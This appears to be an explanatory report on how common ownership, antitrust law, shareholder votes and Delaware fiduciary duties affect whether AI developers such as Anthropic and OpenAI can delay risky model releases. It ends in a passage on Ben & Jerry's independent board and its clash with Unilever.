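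According to its prospectus, Anthropic earned about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can see its prices and commercial terms there. In a passage quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic also warns that the three companies may put other customers first when computing power is short, "including competitors in which they have invested". An investor with stakes in two developers could respond to a pause at one by serving the other, without asking anyone to drop a safety limit.

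*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to some of that funding as well as sales. Anthropic redacted the targets in the public filing, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would have to be to make it miss one.

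### What a common owner would want

Suppose an early release raises developer A's profits by $10 billion and lowers its rival B's by $8 billion, after both have paid for their chips. It also lowers expected profits across the rest of the economy by $3 billion, perhaps because criminals use the model to attack other companies.

An investor that owns 5 percent of A alone gains $0.5 billion from the release. An investor that owns 5 percent of both A and B gains only $0.1 billion. If that second investor also owns 5 percent of the assets that bear the wider loss, it loses $0.05 billion overall and would prefer that A wait.

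The result changes again if a chipmaker profits from the release. Suppose the release leads both developers to spend more to get ahead, and the chipmaker earns an extra $1.5 billion in profit.

| What the investor owns | Gain or loss from early release |
|---|---|
| 5% of A | +$0.5 billion |
| 5% of A and B | +$0.1 billion |
| 5% of A, B and the assets that bear the loss | −$0.05 billion |
| The same, plus 5% of the chipmaker | +$0.025 billion |
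| The same 5% stakes, but the investor is the chipmaker | +$1.45 billion |

The chipmaker favors the release once its extra profit exceeds $50 million. A fund that owns 5 percent of the chipmaker favors it only if that profit exceeds $1 billion. This matters for index funds because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the indexes they follow. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy could profit from a race that harms most of the companies it owns.

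Anthropic's fixed commitments somewhat weaken the suppliers' motive, since a short pause would not reduce those commitments. But the suppliers would lose if the pause led Anthropic to sign a smaller contract next time.

The calculations also include only losses to assets the investors own. If a model injures people or damages public services, much of the harm does not reduce the value of their shares. Diversified owners may therefore want less caution than the public does, even if they sell nothing to developers.

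Economists describe what happens inside the company with a formula. If A's managers serve their owners, and some of those owners also hold shares in B, the managers maximize

A's profit + w × B's profit

where the weight w is

w = (Σ γᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (Σ γᵢ × aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is owner i's share of A's profits, bᵢ is that owner's share of B's profits, and γᵢ is the owner's influence over A's managers. Σ sums over all of A's owners. A ignores its effect on B when w = 0 and behaves as though the two companies had merged when w = 1. O'Brien and Salop set out this approach for competition cases in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), building on earlier work by Rotemberg.

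Suppose A has two influential owners, a fund that holds 5 percent of everything and a founder who holds 15 percent of A and nothing else. If they have equal influence, w is 2.5 ÷ 10, or 0.25. Applying the same weight to the wider losses, A values the release at $10 billion minus a quarter of $11 billion, which is $7.25 billion, and goes ahead. The fund would need about 97 percent of the influence before A held the model back, because the founder gains far more from the release than the fund loses.

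Anthropic's ownership resembles this example. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders as holding about 1.7 billion shares in total, or roughly 13 percent of the company. Their special share lets them outvote everyone else on most shareholder matters. Amazon and Google own about twice as much and have no votes. If votes measure influence and the founders own little of OpenAI, w is close to zero.

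Votes are an imperfect measure of influence, as Microsoft's part in Altman's return showed. But more influence for Amazon would not produce much restraint, because its stake in Anthropic is much larger than its stake in OpenAI. If Anthropic gained $10 billion in value and OpenAI lost $8 billion, Amazon would gain $1.46 billion on its 14.6 percent of Anthropic and lose about $0.14 billion on its initial 1.8 percent of OpenAI. Microsoft would want the opposite outcome, because most of its investment in the two developers is in OpenAI. As shareholders, neither company has much reason to try to end the race between them.

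### Whether common owners change what companies do

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu used US ticket data from 2001 to 2014 to test whether fares on a route rose when the ownership of the airlines competing on it overlapped more. They estimated that fares were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

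To account for the possibility that investors had bought into airlines whose fares were about to rise, the three economists looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The merger increased common ownership on some routes more than on others, for reasons unrelated to air travel. Fares rose more on the routes where the merger was expected to increase common ownership most.

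Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone dispute this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The measure of overlap combines ownership data with each airline's share of passengers. Passenger shares move with fares for many other reasons, and the new analysis found that they, rather than ownership, explained the correlation between overlap and fares. It also questioned how the original study treated airlines in bankruptcy, whose shareholders have little control. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017) estimated a model of airline pricing based on the theory and found no evidence that common owners raised fares.

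Research on other industries is also unsettled. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculated in *Common Ownership in America* (2021) that the average weight implied by the formula for large US companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. If managers followed those weights, much of American business would behave almost like merged monopolies. The same economists tested the theory on breakfast cereal and found that ordinary competition explained prices better.

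*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) suggests how a fund manager with thousands of holdings could affect the fare from Denver to Chicago without intervening. The paper found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance in industries with more common ownership. Executives with weaker incentives may compete less aggressively even if no investor asks them to.

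This mechanism looks weak at AI developers, where founders and staff hold large stakes in a single company. Even if the airline result is right, it concerns owners protecting profits within an industry, and an owner could want higher prices for AI services and still want every model released on time.

### The duty to a single company

James McRitchie, an investor who campaigns on corporate governance, sued the directors of Meta, which develops AI. He argued that they owed duties to shareholders as diversified investors. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit, supported the case as part of its campaign for investors to protect market-wide returns, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

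McRitchie argued that directors owe duties to stockholders, and that sensible stockholders diversify, as many institutions must by law. Diversified stockholders' returns follow the economy as a whole, so he reasoned that directors who raise Meta's profits by harming the economy are failing the people they serve. As evidence that Meta's interests diverged from those of its diversified stockholders, he pointed to internal research on Instagram and teenage mental health. He also compared the $44 billion that Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2021 with the $5 billion in safety spending that its board cited.

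Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024, explaining that directors of a Delaware corporation owe their duties to its stockholders as investors in that particular corporation (Laster, 2024). He acknowledged the problem of harm to outsiders but doubted that the proposed duty was the right remedy. He also held that Delaware Supreme Court precedent prevented him from adopting it.

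Under the proposed rule, directors with large holdings in their own company would have had a conflict of interest with diversified stockholders. If sued, these directors would have had to prove that their decision did not harm the economy. Applied to an AI developer, the rule could have made judges review the release of almost every major model.

A diversified shareholder therefore cannot sue an ordinary Delaware company for racing at the expense of the shareholder's other investments. Laster noted that founders can change this in the charter, where Delaware law lets them limit the company's purpose or redefine directors' duties. It is less clear than it was whether directors may voluntarily limit harm to shareholders' other investments. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) calls the court's refusal to require them to do so unsurprising,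 but objects that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on whether they may choose to limit such harm.

### When owners ask rivals to slow down together

A common owner that wants developers to race less would do best to persuade them all at once, since each fears that pausing alone would help its rivals. But this approach is also the most likely to break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An investor can usually tell each company separately that it favors a longer testing period. If the investor passes assurances between them ("they will wait if you will"), a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement among competitors, organized through their owner.

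A safety motive may not justify restricting competition under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable because it endangered safety.

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had used their stakes in coal companies to push for lower output in the name of climate goals. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed but did not decide whether they were true. The case is a warning to fund managers with stakes in several AI developers, because a safety-minded investor might want to push those developers to limit training runs, much as the states say the three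 managers pushed coal companies to limit output.

The law also makes it safer for investors to stay passive. The Clayton Act, which restricts share purchases that reduce competition, exempts shares bought solely for investment. A fund that presses several companies to cut output may lose that protection. Asking the government to impose a limit on everyone is much less risky, because US law generally protects lobbying even when the proposed rule would restrict competition.

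### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report, and the votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal even if a majority supports it.

Meta's 2022 shareholder meeting tested the diversified owner's case unusually directly. One proposal called for a report on whether Meta's pursuit of its own profit threatened the returns of shareholders who depend on a healthy economy. Another called for the company to investigate the possible harms of the metaverse, its planned virtual world. The board opposed both, as well as two others on mental health and advertising.

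Founder control largely decides such votes in advance. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6 percent of Meta's equity, but his 350 million special shares carried ten votes each, which gave him about 60 percent of all votes. A proposal he opposed could therefore get only about 40 percent, even if every other shareholder backed it. At Anthropic, a proposal can get at most 49.9 percent if the founders use their special share to vote against it.

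This makes the published vote percentages misleading to compare across companies. In February 2024, a proposal asking Apple, which has one vote per share, for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5 percent. The same level of support among Meta's outside shareholders would have appeared as 15 percent.

At Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes, the large fund managers could strongly influence shareholder votes on AI safety, but they rarely use that influence. BlackRock supported about 4 percent of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Both said many of the proposals were too prescriptive or lacked financial merit.

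Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, announced that until the end of September 2026 they would not review most companies' reasons for excluding proposals. During that period, a company could generally exclude a proposal about AI risk on its own judgment, and the shareholder then had to decide whether to sue.

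## What directors owe shareholders when safety costs money

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sue directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Directors might release a model because they fear a suit over lost profit, or hold it back because they fear a suit over an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. It gives directors wide freedom to hold a model back and nearly as much to release it. They have much less freedom when they sell the company or when a release would break the law.

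### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware judge hearing a shareholder's challenge to a board's decision presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. The shareholder can overcome this presumption by showing that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome, that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, or that they acted in bad faith. If the shareholder shows any of these, the directors usually have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. Otherwise the judge upholds any decision with a rational business purpose.

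The business judgment rule protects cautious decisions as well as bold ones. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a Chicago Cubs shareholder sued, claiming the club was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly believed that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. The Illinois court dismissed the suit, partly because a declining neighborhood might eventually hurt the club. Delaware judges give boards similar freedom.

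An AI developer's board can usually give a better reason for giving up profit than Wrigley did, since an accident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. If the directors listen to the safety staff, ask what a delay would cost and record their reasons, a shareholder has little basis for challenging the decision, however large the cost.

Even careless directors rarely pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter waive directors' liability for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have such a waiver. Since 2022, charters have been able to protect senior officers too, though not against suits brought on the company's behalf. A waiver cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. A shareholder therefore has to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing to collect damages from a protected director.

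### When a board gives up too much profit

A board that puts other goals ahead of shareholders' profit can lose in court, as Ford Motor Company's did. In 1916 Henry Ford, who controlled the company, stopped its special dividends because he wanted to cut car prices and expand production. The company had tens of millions of dollars in spare cash. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10 percent of it and made cars of their own, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million and declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit.

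Ford lost partly because he testified candidly that the company had made too much money and should share its success with the public. He could instead have defended lower prices as a way to sell more cars. The court still let him build his new plant, because judges "are not business experts."

Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a classified advertising site, charged nothing for most of its ads, and its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned 28.4 percent of Craigslist and had launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a poison pill, which dilutes the stake of anyone who buys more than a set number of shares. They argued that the pill would protect Craigslist's community-minded culture after their deaths.

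In eBay v. Newmark, Chancellor William Chandler struck down a poison pill that Craigslist's controlling stockholders had adopted to protect its public-service culture, because they had not connected that culture to any benefit for stockholders. He also canceled a share issue that had diluted eBay's stake. But he did not order Craigslist to charge for its ads, and eBay had not asked him to. An ordinary corporation therefore takes much less legal risk by giving up revenue year after year than by locking in that policy against its investors. This is a problem for binding safety limits, which have to hold even if the next board wants to drop them.

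Directors' duty to seek money for shareholders becomes much stricter when they sell the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the board of the cosmetics company Revlon favored one bidder partly because the bidder had promised to protect the company's noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to seek the best price for stockholders.

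Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion in cash for an AI developer and promises to keep its safety limits, while another offers $110 billion in cash and plans to scrap them. If the developer is an ordinary corporation and both offers are equally certain to close, its directors would struggle to justify taking the lower one. They could refuse both and remain independent, but once they decide to sell, they have little legal room to protect the limits at the stockholders' expense.

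### What the public benefit corporation changes

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to name safety as a goal in itself, because profit is only one of the three interests they must balance. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a decision meets the duty to balance them if the directors are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

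The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public's, so it can openly say that it delayed a model to protect the public without explaining how the delay will eventually increase profits. This duty probably also lets the board consider more than price when it sells the company, though the Delaware courts have not settled how *Revlon* applies to PBCs.

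However, the same test protects a board that usually chooses profit. The PBC statute does not rank the three interests, and *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) notes that Delaware courts have not yet defined what balancing them requires. An informed, disinterested board could probably defend using either 3 or 30 percent of a developer's computing power for safety research. OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety decisions, which the statute does not require.

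Members of the public cannot enforce the balance. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, even if the company's conduct harms them. Under section 367, only stockholders who hold at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million of stock if that is less than 2 percent.

Because OpenAI is not listed, its stockholders would need about $17 billion of shares to sue, based on its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation could each sue alone. Amazon's first payment bought about 1.8 percent, so it would need another stockholder to join it. At Anthropic, the $2 million of shares needed to sue was about one ten-thousandth of one percent of the company at its first-day closing value. Many funds could meet that requirement, but they would still have to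 prove that the board's decision was beyond reasonable judgment.

Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also sue in principle, though the PBC statute gives that office no explicit role. Stockholders who won would usually struggle to collect damages. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so a liability waiver can cover it. Founders can use the charter to make directors personally liable, which would make the duty much stronger but could make good directors harder to recruit.

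Outsiders may also know little about how the board balances safety against shareholders' returns. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its stockholders at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. Greg Curtis, who runs a nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the PBC form gives management wide discretion over its own reporting and can become "greenwashing."

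A PBC can also become an ordinary corporation, which removes its directors' balancing duty. Delaware's original 2013 law required approval from two-thirds of each class of shares, but legislators repealed that rule in 2020. Today the board can propose the change as a charter amendment, and a majority of the voting power is normally enough to approve it, though the charter can set a higher threshold.

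### Why directors cannot choose to break the law

The business judgment rule does not let directors knowingly break the law, even if they expect the company to profit. Massey Energy, a coal company, became a test of this principle after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Two years earlier, Massey had pleaded guilty to criminal safety violations over a fatal fire at another mine. The number of safety citations regulators issued to its mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, publicly attacked regulators and their rules.

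Shareholders sued the directors and officers. The board pointed to a new safety committee and several safety programs, but the shareholders argued that the board had left the same management in charge and changed little in practice. In 2011 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, found that their claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The court reasoned that Delaware corporations may do only lawful business, so a director who knowingly causes a company to profit from illegal acts is disloyal to it. Directors who disagree with a law may lobby to change it, but they must try to comply in the meantime.

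The shareholders still recovered nothing from the directors in that suit. Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey in 2011. Years later, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims because the shareholders had lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when they gave up their shares in the merger. Blankenship went to prison for a year, but for conspiring to violate federal mine safety laws.

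Under Delaware law, a legal limit on an AI developer is very different from a voluntary one. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion but break a statute with a maximum fine of $1 million. Directors who approved the release knowing it was illegal would breach their duty of loyalty, even though the company would earn far more than the fine, and no charter waiver could protect them.

California's SB-53 penalizes large developers for violating their own frameworks, so a director who knowingly approves a release that breaches one may be approving a violation of state law. But the developer can revise its framework first, and a director who honestly believes the framework allows the release is not knowingly approving a violation. Stelling and colleagues found vague thresholds in these frameworks, which leave plenty of room for disagreement about what a framework allows.

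### The duty to monitor central risks

Directors can also breach their duty of loyalty by making no real effort to find out what is going wrong at the company. The duty to make this effort comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he warned that a board must try to set up a system for getting important information.

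A shareholder can win a *Caremark* claim by proving either that the directors made no good-faith effort to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. In both cases, the shareholder must also prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, so bad results alone are not enough. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a claim against the board of a bank that had paid $50 million over failures in its money-laundering controls, because the board had put compliance procedures in place and received regular reports.

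These suits are derivative, which means a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the shareholder must first present specific facts showing that most directors could not judge the claim impartially. Most cases fail at this stage.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a company that made almost nothing but ice cream. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had contaminated its plants, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its staff and had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

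Blue Bell's managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the board's minutes for that year omit them and record that an outside sanitation audit "went well." According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. Chief Justice Leo Strine found that this showed only that managers were following routine requirements. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. The case settled for $60 million.

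Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. On each plane, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed the nose down. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) recounts the shareholders' allegation that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding.

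After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing's chief executive waited about a week to write to the board and then assured it that the plane was safe. A newspaper soon reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software. The directors did not press the chief executive, and in February 2019 they formally resolved to delay any investigation of their own. The second plane crashed the following month. The executives in charge of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft did not present to the board until April.

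Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the case against the directors proceed on two grounds. The shareholders alleged that the directors had created no safety reporting system and that they had ignored the warning from the first crash. She dismissed the claims against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue those claims itself. In 2023, a later ruling involving McDonald's confirmed that officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems within their own areas.

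Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. It was roughly 1 percent of the $20 billion or so that the grounding cost the company.

### Whether ignored AI safety warnings could lead to a suit

A frontier developer's board would struggle to deny that model safety is a central risk. Models are the company's main product, and after a serious accident it could lose customers, licenses and access to capital. If the board never discussed dangerous capabilities, a shareholder could make much the same argument as the Blue Bell shareholder did.

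Most large developers already have better procedures than Blue Bell had. OpenAI, for example, has a board-level safety committee, so a shareholder there would have to show that the directors consciously ignored what they learned. Suppose evaluators report in March that a model can break into well-defended systems, and the safety team recommends a halt. The board approves the release without asking for a response to the report. If hackers then used the model to attack banks in June, the March report would be a much clearer warning than a general statement that AI is dangerous.

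Even then, it matters whether the company broke a law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to use *Caremark* to punish boards for taking business risks that turned out badly. Hackers slipped malicious code into an update that SolarWinds, a software company, sent to as many as 18,000 customers. Cybersecurity was central to the business, and the board had gone more than two years without a briefing on it. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022, because they had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith. Laws that require developers to manage serious risks would therefore make oversight claims much easier to bring.

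Shareholders can ask directors to reimburse the developer only for its own losses, not for harm to outsiders. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence. The shareholders could ask the directors to reimburse the developer for losses such as a payment to the hospital or canceled contracts. If the harm never costs the developer anything, the shareholders have no damages to recover. If the harm is large enough to ruin the developer, the directors and their insurers could cover only a tiny part of it.

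*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. This would help warnings reach the directors, but it could also make the directors harder to sue. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains that a reasonable system protects the board from oversight claims if the directors create and monitor it in good faith. The committee could provide that protection even if it recommended release every time.

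Shareholders also need evidence before they sue, and Delaware made some of it harder to obtain in March 2025. Section 220 of its corporate law lets shareholders request company records, but the amended version mostly limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. They can get emails only in narrower circumstances. In the Boeing case, the court relied partly on an email in which a director proposed devoting a full board meeting to quality. The director later recalled that another company had begun every board meeting with product safety. The emails helped show that the directors knew what they had failed to do. A shareholder suing an AI developer today might never see such emails, though minutes that never mention safety would still be useful evidence.

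### One decision in four companies

Suppose a board holds back a model that has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, at a cost of $5 billion in profit. The directors have heard the evidence and have no personal interest in a delay. Now suppose instead that they hear the same evidence and release the model, violating the company's own framework.

| Company | Who can sue | If the board withholds the model | If the board releases it |
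|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Directors almost certainly win | Directors probably win if the framework is purely voluntary |
| PBC | The same, but suits over the balancing duty need 2% or, if listed, up to $2 million of stock | Directors almost certainly win | Directors probably win |
| Company with a controlling founder | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Directors win unless the founder gains from the delay elsewhere | Directors probably win, but their ties to the founder may help the shareholder |
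| Company whose release would break a statute | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf; the state can enforce the statute | Directors almost certainly win | Shareholder has a strong case if the company suffers a loss |

If shareholders sue because the board withheld a model for safety reasons, the size of their loss hardly affects the outcome. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation might have a chance of winning if the directors announced that they no longer cared whether the company made money. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could be more open about their motives, but they would still need to show that they had considered shareholders' interests.

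If a controlling founder owns part of a rival that would benefit from delaying a model's release, the directors might have to prove that the decision to delay was fair. Delaware's 2025 amendments make this less likely by protecting many conflicted transactions that independent directors or the other shareholders approve. The amendments also make it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors. A controlling founder who instead wants the model released usually doesn't need to sue, because they can vote to replace the directors.

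When the board releases the model, the directors' ties to the founder matter more. At Blue Bell, the shareholder needed to show that eight directors could not impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive, and the lower court had counted only seven. Strine counted an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign to name a college building after the finance chief. If a board is full of the founder's old friends, a shareholder could find it easier to get a case past this stage, but would still have to prove that the release was disloyal or made in bad faith.

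The PBC's stockholders could also argue that the directors had failed to balance the public benefit against profit. They would probably lose if the board had weighed the warnings seriously. Stockholders of a listed company might have a stronger claim under federal securities law if executives had told investors that the company followed its framework when they knew it did not. However, the company could avoid that claim by announcing that it had changed its policy.

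The law clearly favors the safety limit only in the last company. A large developer covered by SB-53 may be in that position even if it wrote the framework itself, unless it changed the framework before the release. If the directors knew they were breaking the law and the company lost $8 billion after an accident, shareholders would have a good chance of getting past a motion to dismiss. The case would then probably settle for far less than $8 billion.

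### Whether fiduciary duty forces companies to seek profit

Lawyers often describe profit maximization as a plain legal duty. In *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), the law firm Akin Gump told clients that directors of ordinary corporations traditionally had a duty "to maximize stockholder value in making decisions." Directors who hear this from their lawyers could easily conclude that a costly safety delay is illegal.

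In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), the legal scholar Lynn Stout argued that the law does not require directors to maximize shareholder value. She said that the business judgment rule leaves them free to pursue other goals, and that people give *Dodge v. Ford* far more weight than it deserves. Hart and Zingales hold a similar view.

Strine took the opposite view in a 2015 article, *The Dangers of Denial*. He argued that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must treat stockholders' welfare as the goal, and can consider other interests only as a means to it. *eBay v. Newmark* supports his reading of the law. He also warned that pretending otherwise distracts people from the regulation that could protect them.

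Boards almost always win when shareholders challenge their decisions, and both sides can explain why. Strine is probably right about the goal the law sets for an ordinary corporation, but Stout is right that courts rarely enforce it against a board that can connect its decision to the company's long-term interests. AI developers can nearly always justify a safety delay this way, because an accident could cost them far more. A board that blames fiduciary duty for releasing a dangerous model therefore usually had a choice, unless it was selling the company.

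The argument is weaker still at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that fiduciary duties at the two companies do not stop the people responsible for protecting the mission from putting it ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter see this as a danger to investors, who may lose money on a decision that fails to advance the mission anyway.

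## Boards that can overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

Directors have wide legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but investors at most companies can replace directors who do so. Some companies try to prevent this with a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can override them to protect the company's mission. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have combined guardians, outside investors and a mission that can conflict sharply with profit: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI each openly defied investors over a major decision and lost.

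Guardians usually choose their own successors, as the directors of many charities do. Some can veto only a few kinds of decision, while others appoint a company's whole board. Fried and Reiter call guardians fully insulated if investors cannot remove them, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and partly insulated if a large enough majority of shareholders can, as at Anthropic. Even fully insulated guardians depend on other people to carry out their decisions.

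### Ben & Jerry's agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for profit and social causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board with eleven seats. Nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and could be removed only by a majority of their own group. Unilever filled the other two.

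The agreement gave this board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. The board could block a license or other use of the trademark if a majority reasonably judged it inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept authority over nearly everything else, including finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the other employees. The independent directors could therefore make decisions about the mission, but the people who had to carry them out worked for someone Unilever had chosen.

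The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If so, the board influenced an operational decision that the agreement had left to Unilever. The directors considered suing Unilever at times but did not do so until 2022.

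### The license decision of 2021

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license in Israel since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territories Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. An amended license dropped those territories three months later, but Zinger kept selling in them because Israeli law prohibits companies from refusing customers based on location. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

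The directors did not even control the announcement. They wanted a statement that did not mention continued sales in Israel, but the chief executive had a promise to stay there "through a different arrangement" added to the Ben & Jerry's website. The directors had to send their objection to NBC News.

At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotting Israel. Zinger sued both companies, a shareholder sued Unilever, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, urged the chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later.

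The boycott's cost to Unilever is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and its unpopular bid for part of the drugmaker GSK failed in January 2022. By Gioino's count, the pension funds held almost $1 billion of Unilever securities, less than 1 percent of the company's value. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but it probably explains only part of the losses.

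Unilever defeated the boycott without replacing any directors. In June 2022 it settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring the Israeli business to him, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. The directors could refuse to renew his license, which would soon expire, but as the owner he no longer needed one and could sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

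The directors sued after the transfer had closed, claiming that Unilever had given away control of a brand they were responsible for protecting. The two sides settled in December 2022, before any final ruling on whether Unilever had the right to make the transfer. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers.

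Unilever still controlled the money. It had kept the right to reject Mittal's choices on reasonable grounds, and when it rejected the first two, an arbitrator sided with it. The directors sued again in November 2024 over blocked donations and social media posts. In June 2025 Unilever stopped its payments of about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

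At the end of 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum promptly amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

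The former directors have challenged these changes in court. If they lose, the promise that only independent directors could remove one another will have protected them very little, because the owner could change the eligibility rules.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

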